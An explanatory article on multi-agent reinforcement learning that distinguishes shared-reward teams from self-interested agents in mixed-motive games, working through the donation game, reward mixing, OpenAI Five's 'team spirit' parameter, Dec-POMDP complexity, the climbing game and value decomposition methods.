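# Shared-reward teams and self-interested agents: two meanings of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

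## Two meanings of "cooperative" and where they come from

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning in a shared environment. An agent is a program, such as one controlling a robot or a video game character, that observes its surroundings, acts on them and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. Researchers call agents "cooperative" in two main senses. Usually they mean that the designer trains all the agents on one common reward. Whatever helps one agent then helps them all, and the difficulty is coordinating their actions. In other work, they mean that agents with separate, partly conflicting rewards still reach an outcome that is good for all of them, even though each could gain by backing out.

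An observer cannot always tell from behaviour which kind of cooperation is occurring. Two delivery robots may take turns at a doorway because every late parcel lowers the reward for both, or because each has learned that a robot which pushes ahead gets blocked the next time. Only the robots in the second pair have anything to gain from pushing ahead, so someone who wants to know how AI agents will treat partners with other interests learns much more from that pair.

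### Rewards, games and equilibria

In reinforcement learning, an agent perceives the state of its environment at each time step and takes an action (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2010). The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that measures how good the transition was. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been correct. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of future rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, a basic method, the agent estimates the return that follows each action in each state. After every step, it corrects the estimate using the reward it just received and the estimated return of the best next action.

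With several agents, the standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a discount factor and a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent's reward also depends on everyone's actions, so its return depends on everyone's policies. This creates a difficulty that single-agent learning doesn't have, because the agents all learn at once and the best policy for one can change whenever another changes its own.

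The two meanings of "cooperative" differ in what they assume about the agents' reward functions. If R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N, the agents have a shared reward, also called a common reward, team reward or common payoff. If there are two agents and R₁ = −R₂, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the game is zero-sum. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, with interests that partly coincide and partly conflict. Du and colleagues credit this three-way taxonomy to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. The structures can also combine. In a match between two teams, teammates share a reward, the two teams have opposed rewards, and the game as a whole is mixed.

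A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. When agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because a change that raised one agent's reward would raise the common reward too, and the joint policy would not have been the best. This argument does not hold when the agents' rewards differ.

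### The donation game

A small game shows the breakdown. Two players decide at the same time whether to give up 5 so that the other receives 7. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives** | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 gives, player 1 gets 2 by giving and 7 by keeping. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets −5 by giving and 0 by keeping. Keeping is better by 5 in both cases because the giver loses 5 by giving, and the same holds for player 2. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore that both keep and get 0, although each would get 2 if both gave. This is the donation game, and with these payoffs it is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a social dilemma.

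Du and colleagues, following the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, describe a social dilemma as a tension between individual and collective rationality. All the agents do better if all cooperate than if none does, yet each is tempted to defect while the others cooperate, or afraid to be the only one cooperating. The donation game creates both motives, because a player gets 7 instead of 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, and −5 by cooperating alone.

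Some mixed-motive games are not dilemmas. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online curriculum, includes an exercise about two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate. Each slightly prefers a different meeting place, so their interests conflict a little, but once both are heading for the same place, neither gains by going elsewhere. They need to coordinate, which means choosing actions that fit together, and that can be hard even for agents whose interests coincide completely.

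### Economists' teams and Tan's hunters

The idea of a group with a single objective is older than multi-agent learning. The economist Jacob Marschak wanted to study organizations with the new mathematics of decisions, games and communication. He thought the task was too big to take on all at once, so he started with the team, which *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) calls "a particularly simple form of organization". *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) covered the mathematics the same year. In a 1972 book, Marschak and Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006).

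Marschak and Radner deliberately removed the conflict to study the many difficulties that remained. In Radner (2018), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, the members of a team have common interests and beliefs, but they control different decisions and may act on different information. The problem is to determine who should know what, who should decide what, and which decision rules are efficient once that is fixed. Radner places team theory midway between the theory of one person deciding under uncertainty and the theory of games, because a team has several decision-makers, as a game does, but they all have the same payoff.

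The theory has no need to persuade the members, because people whose interests are fully shared have an automatic incentive to cooperate, as Pratt and Zeckhauser observe in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*. A central authority can work out what message each member should send and what each should do with the information it has, and can count on them to do it. Pratt and Zeckhauser contrast this with cases such as architects, whose fees a client has to arrange so that they have a suitable interest in holding down construction costs. Economists soon extended the word "team" beyond the conflict-free case, though. *Economic Analysis of Teams* also quotes Bengt Holmstrom's looser 1982 definition, a group of individuals organized so that their productive inputs are related. This leaves open whether the individuals want the same thing, so "team" is ambiguous in much the same way as "cooperative".

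An early and much simpler use of "cooperative" in reinforcement learning fits neither of the two main meanings. Tan's 1993 paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared independent learners with "cooperative" ones, meaning agents that pass information to one another. They could share what they currently sense, whole episodes of past experience, or the policies they have learned. The agents were hunters that chased randomly moving prey over a grid and learned by Q-learning. Each hunter received a reward for any capture it took part in and a small penalty for every move that didn't lead to one, and it maximized its own long-term reward.

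Sharing helped under some conditions. A hunter that received reports from a scout caught its prey in fewer steps if the scout could see far enough. When two hunters scouted for each other but could see only a very short distance, the extra information hindered their training. Hunters that pooled policies or episodes learned faster than independent ones but eventually performed no better. In the last experiments, Tan required two hunters to capture prey together. Independent hunters then often chased different prey and failed. Hunters that could also sense their partner started more slowly, because they had many more situations to learn about, but later did much better. Tan concluded that "cooperative behavior can emerge from greedy learning hunters".

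That sentence does not show self-interested agents overcoming a dilemma, because the two hunters' rewards never differed. Tan gave them separate rewards, but every capture needed both hunters and rewarded both, and every fruitless move penalized both equally. In the earlier experiments, where one hunter could catch the prey alone, a hunter that reported its position may well have helped the other collect the reward. But Tan had built the exchange into the program, so no hunter could learn to withhold its information. One question he left for later work was what would happen if hunters shared their rewards. He therefore saw a shared reward as one more way of cooperating to try, whereas later writers made it the definition of cooperation.

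Researchers still study what Tan studied, but usually under another name. Buşoniu and colleagues say that agents with similar tasks can benefit from exchanging experience through communication, teaching or imitation, but they use "cooperative" only for a property of the rewards.

### From common reward to the experimenter's intent

The definition by rewards is naturally expressed as a Markov game in which all agents share one reward function. Du and colleagues trace this model, the multi-agent Markov decision process, to a 1996 paper by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier; others have called it a team Markov game. It is attractive because every agent has the same value function, so a designer can treat the group as one decision-maker whose action combines everyone's actions, and apply ordinary single-agent methods. This is Marschak and Radner's team in an environment that changes as the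 agents act, but without the separate information that made their teams interesting. Later researchers restored that separate information in the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, where each team member acts on its own incomplete observations.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2005 survey by Liviu Panait and Sean Luke and one of the standard references, describes its subject as agents that try to solve tasks jointly or to maximize utility. Panait and Luke consider defining "cooperative" by joint shared reward, but reject that definition as too restrictive for the literature they had to cover. They propose defining it by the experimenter's intent instead. Work counts as cooperative if someone designs the problem and the learning system in the hope of encouraging cooperation, even if the agents fail to cooperate.

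Panait and Luke had a practical reason for using such a broad definition. Designers who want teamwork often have good reasons not to reward every agent equally. When all agents receive the same reward, which Panait and Luke call a "global reward", it carries little information about who earned it, and an idle agent receives as much as a busy one. A "local reward" instead depends only on what the agent itself has done. Panait and Luke report experiments by Tucker Balch in which local rewards led to faster learning and gave better results in foraging, where robots collect items and carry them home, while the global reward gave better results in robot soccer.

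Local rewards can bring back the conflict that the designer meant to leave out, as Panait and Luke point out. They imagine two foraging robots, each rewarded for its own speed in gathering items, that reach a narrow bridge at the same time. Neither is willing to let the other go first, since waiting would reduce its reward. They warn that such a scheme can accidentally create highly non-cooperative situations, and that an agent rewarded only for its own work has no rational incentive to help others. The study of these robots would still count as cooperative multi-agent learning by their definition, so the agents in a paper with that label may not share one reward.

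Panait and Luke use "fully cooperative" for the narrower case, in which a global reward is split equally among all the agents. They also use "global reward" in a broader sense, which requires only that whenever one learner's reward rises, everyone's does. Unequal shares can meet this requirement, so they need not create a conflict. If one robot always receives a third of the team's earnings and its partner two thirds, both still rank all joint policies in the same order, and neither can gain at the other's expense.

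Buşoniu and colleagues define the narrow term in the usual formal way. In a fully cooperative game all agents have the same reward function, and in a fully competitive game two agents have opposite rewards. All other games are mixed. They describe mixed games as "neither cooperative nor competitive". This works as a label for reward functions, but the donation game is mixed, so two agents that learned to give in every round would be cooperating in the everyday sense in a game that is not classed as cooperative.

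### Cooperation between agents with different interests

People studied learning in mixed games long before it became a recognized branch of research on cooperation. Panait and Luke already mention work by Mahendra Sekaran and Sandip Sen on agents that reciprocate help while avoiding exploitation by unfriendly partners, which is cooperation in the second sense. Most of the classical examples were small, however. In the donation game, for instance, giving and keeping are single actions that the designer has labelled in advance. According to Du and colleagues, Joel Leibo and colleagues extended the social dilemma in 2017 to environments spread out in space and time, where agents have to learn complex behaviour. In these sequential social dilemmas, cooperating and defecting are whole policies rather than single labelled actions, so an agent may be selfish in the way it moves about or uses a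 common resource.

Leibo also co-wrote the 2023 review, which gives the second meaning as much weight as the first. In it, Du and colleagues divide cooperative multi-agent learning into two main branches, team-based and mixed-motive. They also explain why the branches have different technical problems. All members of a team receive the same reward, so if one does something useful while another gets in the way, it is impossible to tell from the reward which one helped. Agents in a mixed-motive game each have their own reward, which is easier to learn from. But such games contain many poor equilibria, and agents that each learn to improve their own reward can settle into one of them.

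The review uses "cooperative" at two levels, so it does not quite settle the vocabulary. The word is the heading over both branches and, a few pages later, the name of the setting in which agents share a common reward. Du and colleagues also include in that setting a variant in which agents have distinct, possibly private, reward functions and the aim is to maximize their average. Whether these agents count as a team or as self-interested depends on whether each one's learning rule maximizes the average or its own reward.

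The field known as cooperative AI has shifted its emphasis entirely to the second meaning. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells its students that the field concentrates on mixed-motive settings. Its reasons include that most real interactions are mixed-motive, including those in families and workplaces, and that companies already have commercial incentives to make agents perform well in fully cooperative settings, so the harder cases are more likely to be neglected. "Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning" and "cooperative AI" thus often refer to different problems, and researchers disagree about which better deserves to be called cooperative.

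When judging a particular result, the name matters less than whether an agent could raise its own reward by letting the others down. In the donation game, if both players are giving and one stops, that player gains 5 and the other loses 7. Suppose the actions and payments stay the same, but each agent is trained on the sum of the two payoffs. That sum is 4 if both give, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so an agent that stops giving lowers its own reward by 2, whatever its partner does. It may still fail to give because of poor learning or a random slip.

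## How to find out what each agent is rewarded for

To judge whether an agent could gain by letting its partners down, a reader must know which number the agent learned to maximize. This is often hard to work out from a paper, because "the reward" could mean any of four things. The first is the payoff that the rules of the game assign to each player. The second is the training reward that the learning algorithm uses, which may be that payoff or something the researchers computed from it. The third is the score reported in the results section. The fourth is what the principal, the person or organization the agent acts for, has an interest in, and this may not match any of the other three.

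All four can differ even in the donation game. A researcher might train both agents on the sum of the two payoffs, plot how often both donate, and then hand the agents to two companies that each care only about their own earnings. If the curve climbs to 100%, it looks the same as it would if each agent had maximized its own payoff and learned to reciprocate.

### Where to look

The payoffs are usually in the description of the environment or in the code that advances the game by one step. The training reward is harder to find because researchers can change it anywhere between that code and the learning algorithm. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, examined five common software tools for multi-agent learning and found that all five leave calculating rewards to the environment. Researchers who want a different reward structure for the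 same game therefore usually have to modify the environment or wrap it in extra code. One of the tools, MARLlib, has separate cooperative versions of its environments, in which new reward code replaces the original. As a result, two research groups can report using the same environment when they trained their agents on different rewards.

A paper's text does not always make clear what each agent is rewarded for. Maisonhaute and colleagues discuss the 2017 paper in which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG, a method for training several agents together. In one experiment, the agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Lowe and colleagues describe the reward for covering landmarks as collective, but leave it unclear whether a collision penalizes every agent or only those that collide. The answer is in the released code, which first penalizes the colliding agents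 and then spreads the penalty over the whole group, so all the agents have the same reward. Without that second step, an agent that crossed a crowded spot to reach a free landmark would have risked a penalty alone, while every agent benefited from the coverage, which could have created a conflict of interest. Lowe and colleagues report the agents' average distance from the landmarks and the number of collisions, but readers could not tell from either figure which version of the reward was used.

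The scores shown in a paper's graphs are a poor guide to the training reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues ran an experiment in which agents collect resources from sites with limited stock. They tested four rules for computing rewards, kept everything else fixed, and each time plotted the total of all the agents' rewards before any redistribution. The four curves differed substantially. Plotting the same total makes the comparison fair, but only some of the agents were trained to raise it. Under one of the rules, each agent received only what it had earned itself.

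The code does not contain the principal's interests. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, where an engineer can write the car's reward but not the rewards of the people who use it. Sometimes a paper describes an intended use from which a reader can infer whose interests are at stake. Often the agents in an experiment have no principal other than the researchers, and the question of whose interests they serve arises only when someone wants to apply the result.

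### The donation game with a shared reward

With the sum of the two payoffs as the reward of both agents, each outcome of the donation game has a single value.

| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives** | 4 | 2 |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 2 | 0 |

Giving is now dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma is gone. An agent that gives is choosing the larger of two rewards. Ivanov and colleagues, who use the same four payoffs in their example, argue that blending agents' interests this way "makes the setting itself more cooperative" rather than the agents.

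Training on the sum removes the dilemma for the agents but not for their principals, the two companies. Suppose each company can deploy either an agent trained on the sum, which always gives, or an agent trained on its own payoff, which always keeps. If both deploy giving agents, each earns 2. If one company switches to a keeping agent, it earns 7 and leaves the other with −5. If both switch, they earn nothing, so the choice of which agent to deploy is itself a donation game.

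### Mixing an agent's own payoff with the average

Researchers can also go part of the way. Let pᵢ be agent i's own payoff and let t be a number between 0 and 1. Each agent receives

rᵢ = (1 − t) · pᵢ + t · (p₁ + p₂)/2.

At t = 0 the agents are purely self-interested, and at t = 1 they share one reward, the average. (Whether they share the average or the sum makes no difference to which action is better, since one is half the other.)

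An agent that switches from keeping to giving lowers its own payoff by 5 and raises its partner's by 7, so the average rises by 1. Its reward therefore changes by −5(1 − t) + t, or 6t − 5, which is positive only if t is greater than 5/6 (about 0.83). The partner's action doesn't affect this change, so giving is dominant above this threshold and keeping is dominant below it.

| t | Both give | Agent gives alone | Agent keeps, partner gives | Both keep | Change from giving |
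|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −5 | 7 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5/6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Below 5/6 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, although a milder one. At t = 0.8 the agent's reward depends mostly on the average, but the agent still gains 0.2 by keeping. If agents in this range learn to give, their reward for the single round cannot explain it. They may have learned to reciprocate over many rounds, or they may not have finished learning. Above 5/6 a purely reward-maximizing agent gives, so giving needs no further explanation. At exactly 5/6 an agent is indifferent between giving and keeping, and all four outcomes are equilibria.

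Behaviour can change much less sharply than incentives do. At t = 0.85, giving adds only 0.1 to the reward, so an agent that explores a lot or learns from noisy estimates could take a long time to detect the difference. A graph of giving against t may therefore rise smoothly through the threshold, so the graph is not a reliable way to locate it.

The 5/6 threshold also applies only to this game. If a gift lowers the giver's reward by c and raises the partner's by b, the threshold for two agents is 2c/(b + c). When c is 5 and b is 20, giving is worthwhile from t = 0.4 upwards. The threshold is higher in larger groups because each agent receives a smaller share of any change in the total. If five agents share the average and one gives up 5 so that another gains 7, the average rises by only 0.4 and the threshold is about 0.93. If a paper reports t without the payoffs, readers can't tell whether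 a dilemma remains.

Not every mixture has a single t. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a traffic-signal system from 2022 in which each intersection is an agent. Each agent's reward combines the local traffic with the rewards of neighbouring intersections, weighted by how strongly they are correlated. For this system, the same calculation needs the weight each agent puts on each neighbour.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

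OpenAI used this kind of mixture in OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and only winning counts. A win comes too late in the match to show which of many thousands of actions helped, so the researchers also rewarded events that human players generally consider good, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They credited some events to a single hero and others to the whole team. As the match went on, they scaled down all rewards except the one for winning, so that the late game would not dominate the learning.

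The researchers then combined each hero's raw reward, ρᵢ, with the mean over its team, ρ̄, to get a final reward of (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄. They called τ "team spirit". The formula is the one above with five agents instead of two, but the purpose was different. The researchers wanted the heroes to work for the whole team's success, which corresponds to τ = 1. They started with a lower value because a more selfish reward gave each hero a clearer signal while it learned the basics of fighting.

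In OpenAI Five's original training run, OpenAI raised τ, the weight on the team's average reward, from 0.3 to 1.0. It then trained a new system from scratch, called Rerun, with a simpler schedule. τ started at 0.3 again and began moving to 0.8 after about 13 days. OpenAI had planned to go on to 1.0, but Rerun matched the original system's skill before then. So the agents were trained on a fully shared reward only at the end of the original run.

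Suppose a hero gives up c in raw reward to bring its teammates b in total. By the formula, its final reward rises only if b is more than 1 + 5(1 − τ)/τ times c. That multiple is about 12.7 at τ = 0.3, 2.25 at τ = 0.8 and 1 at τ = 1. Rerun's heroes therefore finished training with a reward that still penalized some sacrifices that would have benefited the team. The formula doesn't show how common such situations were in play. All five heroes also ran copies of one network, so we can learn little from them about independently trained agents with rival interests.

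The researchers compared several values of τ early in training. Heroes with τ = 0 learned fastest at first, but those with τ = 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The researchers hypothesized that τ = 1.0 would be best later in training.

They measured success by match results and TrueSkill, a rating computed from wins and losses against a pool of reference agents, rather than by any of these rewards. A score can improve while the training reward barely changes. During debugging, a team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. The training reward stayed about the same, which is probably why the optimizer had not already made this change.

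### Private rewards, potential games and rival teams

One reward structure that is harder to classify gives each agent a private reward but makes the team average the goal. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2021) also count this as cooperative in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms*. Each agent sees only part of what it is supposed to maximize, so the agents have to communicate. In the donation game, player 1 would observe that a gift lowers its own payoff by 5 and would need to learn from player 2 that the gift raised player 2's payoff by 7. If player 1 updates its policy using only its own payoff, it will learn to keep, even if the paper describes the goal as the team average.

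If each agent's update uses an estimate of the average instead, the agents are a team, and their private rewards are information about a common goal. This holds only as long as nobody tampers with that information. Suppose each agent reports its own costs and gains, and both act to maximize the reported average. If player 1 claims that a gift costs it 20, its giving appears to lower the average by 6.5. The plan that maximizes the reported average is then for player 1 to keep and player 2 to give, so player 1 collects 7 instead of 2. An agent that maximizes the true average has no reason to lie, since the lie lowers that average from 2 to 1, but a company that controls the agent's reports does have a reason.

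Potential games are another borderline case. In these games, whenever one agent alone changes its behaviour, its own reward changes by exactly as much as a single function Φ, the potential, which is the same for all agents. The agents' rewards may differ, but any such change that benefits the agent making it also raises Φ. Zhang, Yang and Başar point out that a game with a common reward is a special case, in which the potential is the common accumulated reward.

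Agents in a potential game can still have a conflict that matters, as the donation game shows. Switching from keeping to giving changes an agent's reward by 6t − 5 whatever its partner does, so the mixed game has the potential Φ = (6t − 5) × (number of givers). At t = 0.9, Φ is highest when both give. The two agents still receive different rewards if only one of them gives, but each has an incentive to do what is best for both. At t = 0, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and it is still a potential game. Φ is then −5 times the number of givers, which is highest when nobody gives, so the agents' incentives align on the outcome that is worst for the pair. A reader who sees "potential game" in a paper therefore still has to check whether the potential rises and falls with social welfare.

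Games between teams, which Zhang, Yang and Başar also class as mixed, cause a different confusion. In OpenAI Five with τ = 1, teammates receive the same reward, so no hero can gain at a teammate's expense. The researchers also subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. This makes the ten rewards add up to zero, so the two teams gain nothing by cooperating with each other. The game as a whole is mixed but contains no social dilemma, either within the teams or between them. With a lower τ, a hero can again gain at a teammate's expense, while the contest between the teams remains zero-sum. It is therefore best to compare rewards within teams and across them separately.

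### A short procedure

1. Write down what each agent gets from the game itself under each outcome that matters, using the rules or the environment's code.
2. Trace that number to the point where the learning algorithm uses it. Look in the appendix, the table of training settings and any code wrapped around the environment for sums, averages, penalties and added bonuses. If the mixture changed during training, note the final value as well as the first.
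3. Recompute the outcomes with the training reward, and work out what one agent would gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If all agents have the same reward, or fixed positive multiples of it, they are a team. If their rewards differ, it remains to be shown whether the difference creates a dilemma.
4. Record the reported score separately, and do not infer the training reward from it.
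5. Ask who would deploy the agents, and repeat step 3 with the principals' payoffs, treating the choice of agent as the action.

If you can't complete step 2 from the paper or its code, the training reward is unknown, and the word "cooperative" in the title is not enough to determine it.

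## What agents with a shared reward still have to solve

A shared reward removes any incentive to let a partner down, but the agents still have to work out what to do. Two robots that earn the same reward for moving a box can push against each other because each sees only its own side of the box. Most papers on "cooperative" multi-agent learning study failures like this, in which the agents share a goal but don't achieve it.

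### One goal, separate observations

The usual model for such a team is the Dec-POMDP, a Markov game with a shared reward in which each agent sees only its own observations instead of the full state. The table lists its elements, with the two robots as the example.

| Element | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, …, n | The members of the team | The two robots |
| States S | Everything about the environment that matters | Positions of the box and both robots |
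| Actions | A set for each agent; one choice from each set makes a joint action | Push, turn or wait |
| Transition function P | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | How far the box slides if one robot pushes, or both |
| Reward function r | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | Progress of the box towards its target |
| Observations Z | What each agent can perceive | The picture from a robot's own camera |
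| Observation function O | The probability of each observation | How often a camera misses the other robot |
| Horizon T or discount factor γ | How many steps count, or how much later rewards count | 50 steps |

An agent's policy maps its own history of observations to an action, and a joint policy consists of one such policy per agent. If the robots could instantly share everything they saw at every step, a designer could treat them as a single agent controlling both. But sending messages takes time that the robots could spend moving the box, and sometimes they can't send any.

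Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much harder this makes the problem, a result they first presented in 2000. They asked whether, given a full description of a Dec-POMDP, a horizon T and a target K, there is a joint policy whose expected total reward is at least K. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. Dec-POMDPs therefore provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. With a single agent that sees the state, the same question is P-complete,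 so efficient algorithms exist. If the single agent's observations are incomplete, the question is PSPACE-complete, and the exact algorithms take exponential rather than doubly exponential time.

A double exponential can come from the number of possible policies. Suppose each agent receives one of two observations before each of five actions, and chooses between two actions each time. It then has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible histories, so there are 2⁶² policies for one agent and 2¹²⁴ for the pair, about 2 × 10³⁷. An agent acting alone also has 2⁶² policies, but it needn't compare them all. It can work back from the last step and find the best action for each history separately, because that action depends only on the probabilities of the states. This doesn't work with two agents, because the best action for one also depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the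 first agent never sees.

Bernstein and colleagues make the same point in their proof with a puzzle about tiling a huge square grid, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment shows each of the two agents a randomly drawn position, and each agent names a tile for its position. The tiles must be identical if the positions are the same and allowed to touch if the positions are adjacent, and the top left corner needs one particular tile. The team receives 0 if its two tiles pass these checks and −1 if they don't.

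A single agent that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that go together. When two agents each see only one position, they need a plan for the whole grid before they start, because neither knows which of its partner's tiles its own will have to fit. They can be sure of a reward of 0 only if both follow the same valid tiling. The grid can be enormous compared with the description of the game, since 40 coin flips are enough to draw two positions on a grid of more than a million squares.

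With three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state. The difficulty comes from dividing this information among the agents. This is a worst-case result about exact solutions, so it doesn't rule out good approximate policies, and many practical tasks are much easier than the tiling puzzle.

### The climbing game

Agents that share a reward can miss the best outcome even in a game with one state, where the only thing hidden from each agent is its partner's next move. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with the climbing game, in which each agent chooses an action and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions.

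| | B: left | B: centre | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A: middle** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A: bottom** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is obviously 11 to anyone who can see the table. The agents can't see it. They are independent learners, which means that each runs Q-learning on its own three actions and ignores the other agent. Early in training both explore a lot, so each is in effect playing against a random partner, and its estimates approach these averages:

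| Agent A | Average | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −6.33 | Left | −6.33 |
| Middle | −7.67 | Centre | −5.67 |
| Bottom | 3.67 | Right | 1.67 |

The actions that lead to 11 look terrible because they can also lead to −30. So A begins to favour bottom and B right, and they earn 5.

With A mostly playing bottom, B gets 0 from left, 6 from centre and 5 from right, so in time B moves to centre and both earn 6. Against centre, A gets −30 from top, 7 from middle and 6 from bottom, so A moves to middle and both earn 7. The climb ends at this equilibrium, because the reward falls to −30 or 6 if A alone changes, and to −30 or 0 if B alone changes.

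To raise their reward from 7 to 11, both agents would have to switch at the same time. If A expects B to play left with probability p and centre otherwise, top has an expected reward of 41p − 30 and bottom has 6 − 6p, so top is A's best action only if p is above 36/47, or about 77%. B's occasional exploratory moves don't bring p close to that, and both agents explore less as training goes on.

Claus and Boutilier proved that, under fairly standard conditions, agents in games like this almost surely settle on an equilibrium, but it need not be the best one. They also tried agents that observe their partner's actions and learn a value for every cell of the table. These did little better. Although they had learned that top and left together give a reward of 11, each agent chose its action based on how often its partner had played each action, and the partner had hardly ever played the one needed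 for that reward.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran the game 500 times with each of several learning methods. Plain Q-learning found the joint action worth 11 in 16% of trials, even with the best exploration settings they could find. An optimistic method found it every time. Each agent in effect remembers the best result it got from an action and attributes anything worse to its partner's exploration, so A values top at 11 and B values left at 11.

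Optimism fails when rewards are noisy. If the 7 became a coin flip between 14 and 0, an optimistic agent would treat middle and centre as worth 14. When Matignon and colleagues made that cell's reward random, keeping its average at 7, the optimistic method's success rate fell from 100% to 7%. Another method, which also tracks how often the best reward occurs, still found the 11 in every trial of that version. When every cell was random, it succeeded in 58% of trials.

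The climbing agents stuck at 7 could both do better, as could the two players in the donation game who both keep and get 0. A short conversation would help the climbing agents. If they agreed on top and left, each would keep to the agreement, since an agent that broke it alone would lose at least 11. In the donation game, however, a player that had agreed to give would still gain 5 by keeping.

### Who earned the reward

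More agents and longer episodes add the problem of credit assignment, working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the result. When all agents receive the same reward, an agent may be rewarded for something its teammate did out of its sight. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call these spurious rewards in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. For example, an agent that happened to be turning in circles when its teammate scored may learn to turn in circles.

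They also describe the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful first and the other learns to do nothing, because its exploration gets in the way and lowers the team's reward. Their example is a football team rewarded for goals. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the better player scores from half its shots and the weaker from one in ten. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team's expected goals fall by 0.4. The weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that might have made it a second scorer.

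A lazy agent looks like a free rider but has different incentives. A free rider gains by letting others do the work and taking a share of the proceeds, whereas the lazy footballer gets the same low reward as its teammate and would get more if it learned to play well. Like the agents at 7, it is stuck because the first steps towards the better policy lower its reward. Idleness can also be the right choice, as when one robot waits to let another through a door.

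Whether idleness is a learning failure or defection therefore depends on the reward function. If a designer penalizes each robot separately for the energy it uses, an idle robot may well be free-riding, because it avoids the penalty and still benefits from the others' work. But those robots no longer have a shared reward. Checking a paper's reward function for individual penalties like this one can help a reader interpret lazy agents.

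### Training together and acting apart

Much of the research since 2017 tackles these problems by giving the learning algorithm information that the agents will not have after training. In a simulator, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations to adjust the policies, but each finished policy uses only its own agent's history. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution.

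The value decomposition network, or VDN, is a simple example. Sunehag and colleagues train one estimate of the team's return, Q_tot, but build it as a sum of terms, one for each agent:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n.

Q_tot is the sum of the Qᵢ, and each Qᵢ depends only on agent i's own history and action. If every agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ, the joint action therefore maximizes Q_tot. Training on the team's return also divides the credit among the agents, since the Qᵢ have to add up to that return.

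A sum can represent only games in which an agent's action is worth the same whatever its partner does. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the consequence in a game with two steps. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between a safe game, in which both agents get 7 whatever they do, and a second game with these payoffs:

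| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

Here, switching from A to B adds 1 to the reward if the partner plays A and 7 if the partner plays B. A sum of per-agent values has to add the same amount in both cases. The sum with the smallest squared error gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, and VDN learned values close to these, with 6.51 in place of the 8. Since 6.51 is less than the safe game's reward of 7, agent 1 chooses the safe game and the team never gets the reward of 8.

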